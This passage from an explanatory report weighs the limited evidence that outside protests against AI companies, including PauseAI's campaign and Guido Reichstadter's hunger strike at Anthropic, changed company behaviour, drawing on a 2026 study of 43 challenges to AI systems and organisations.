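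The evidence that protests by outsiders changed anything is weaker. The best candidate is Google DeepMind's naming of its outside testers in August 2025. PauseAI had asked for exactly that, but so had journalists, and the June protest contributed at most as part of a longer campaign that included the lawmakers' letter. The AI Security Institute's early access to Gemini 3 Pro matches the protesters' demands less closely, because they had asked only who tested Google's models and when.

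Nobody involved has publicly given the protests as a reason for Demis Hassabis's remark at Davos about a pause or for Anthropic's training delay, though the delay, unlike the remark, was a change of plan.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) suggests why protesters have had so little visible success. It examined 43 cases in which people challenged an AI system or the organisation behind it, including Guido Reichstadter's 30-day hunger strike at Anthropic, and found no reported dialogue between him and the company. Challengers' prospects depended on how tangible the harm was and whom they could blame for it, whether they had allies and publicity, what the organisation would lose by giving in, whether anyone could enforce a decision, and how they defined the problem. Reichstadter had publicity, but he had few allies, the harm he feared lay in the future,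 and he was demanding that Anthropic give up its main business, which no regulator could have enforced.

The study can't be used to estimate how often protest works, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented, high-impact cases and stopped adding more when they no longer learned anything new. Small protests that everyone ignored are probably missing. Even among prominent cases, they found that success was often partial or reversible.

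A lack of evidence also does not prove that the protests had no effect. Companies may hide their concessions, and employees who changed their minds because of a protest may never have told anyone. Former employees or internal documents released by a court are most likely to reveal such effects, if they exist.
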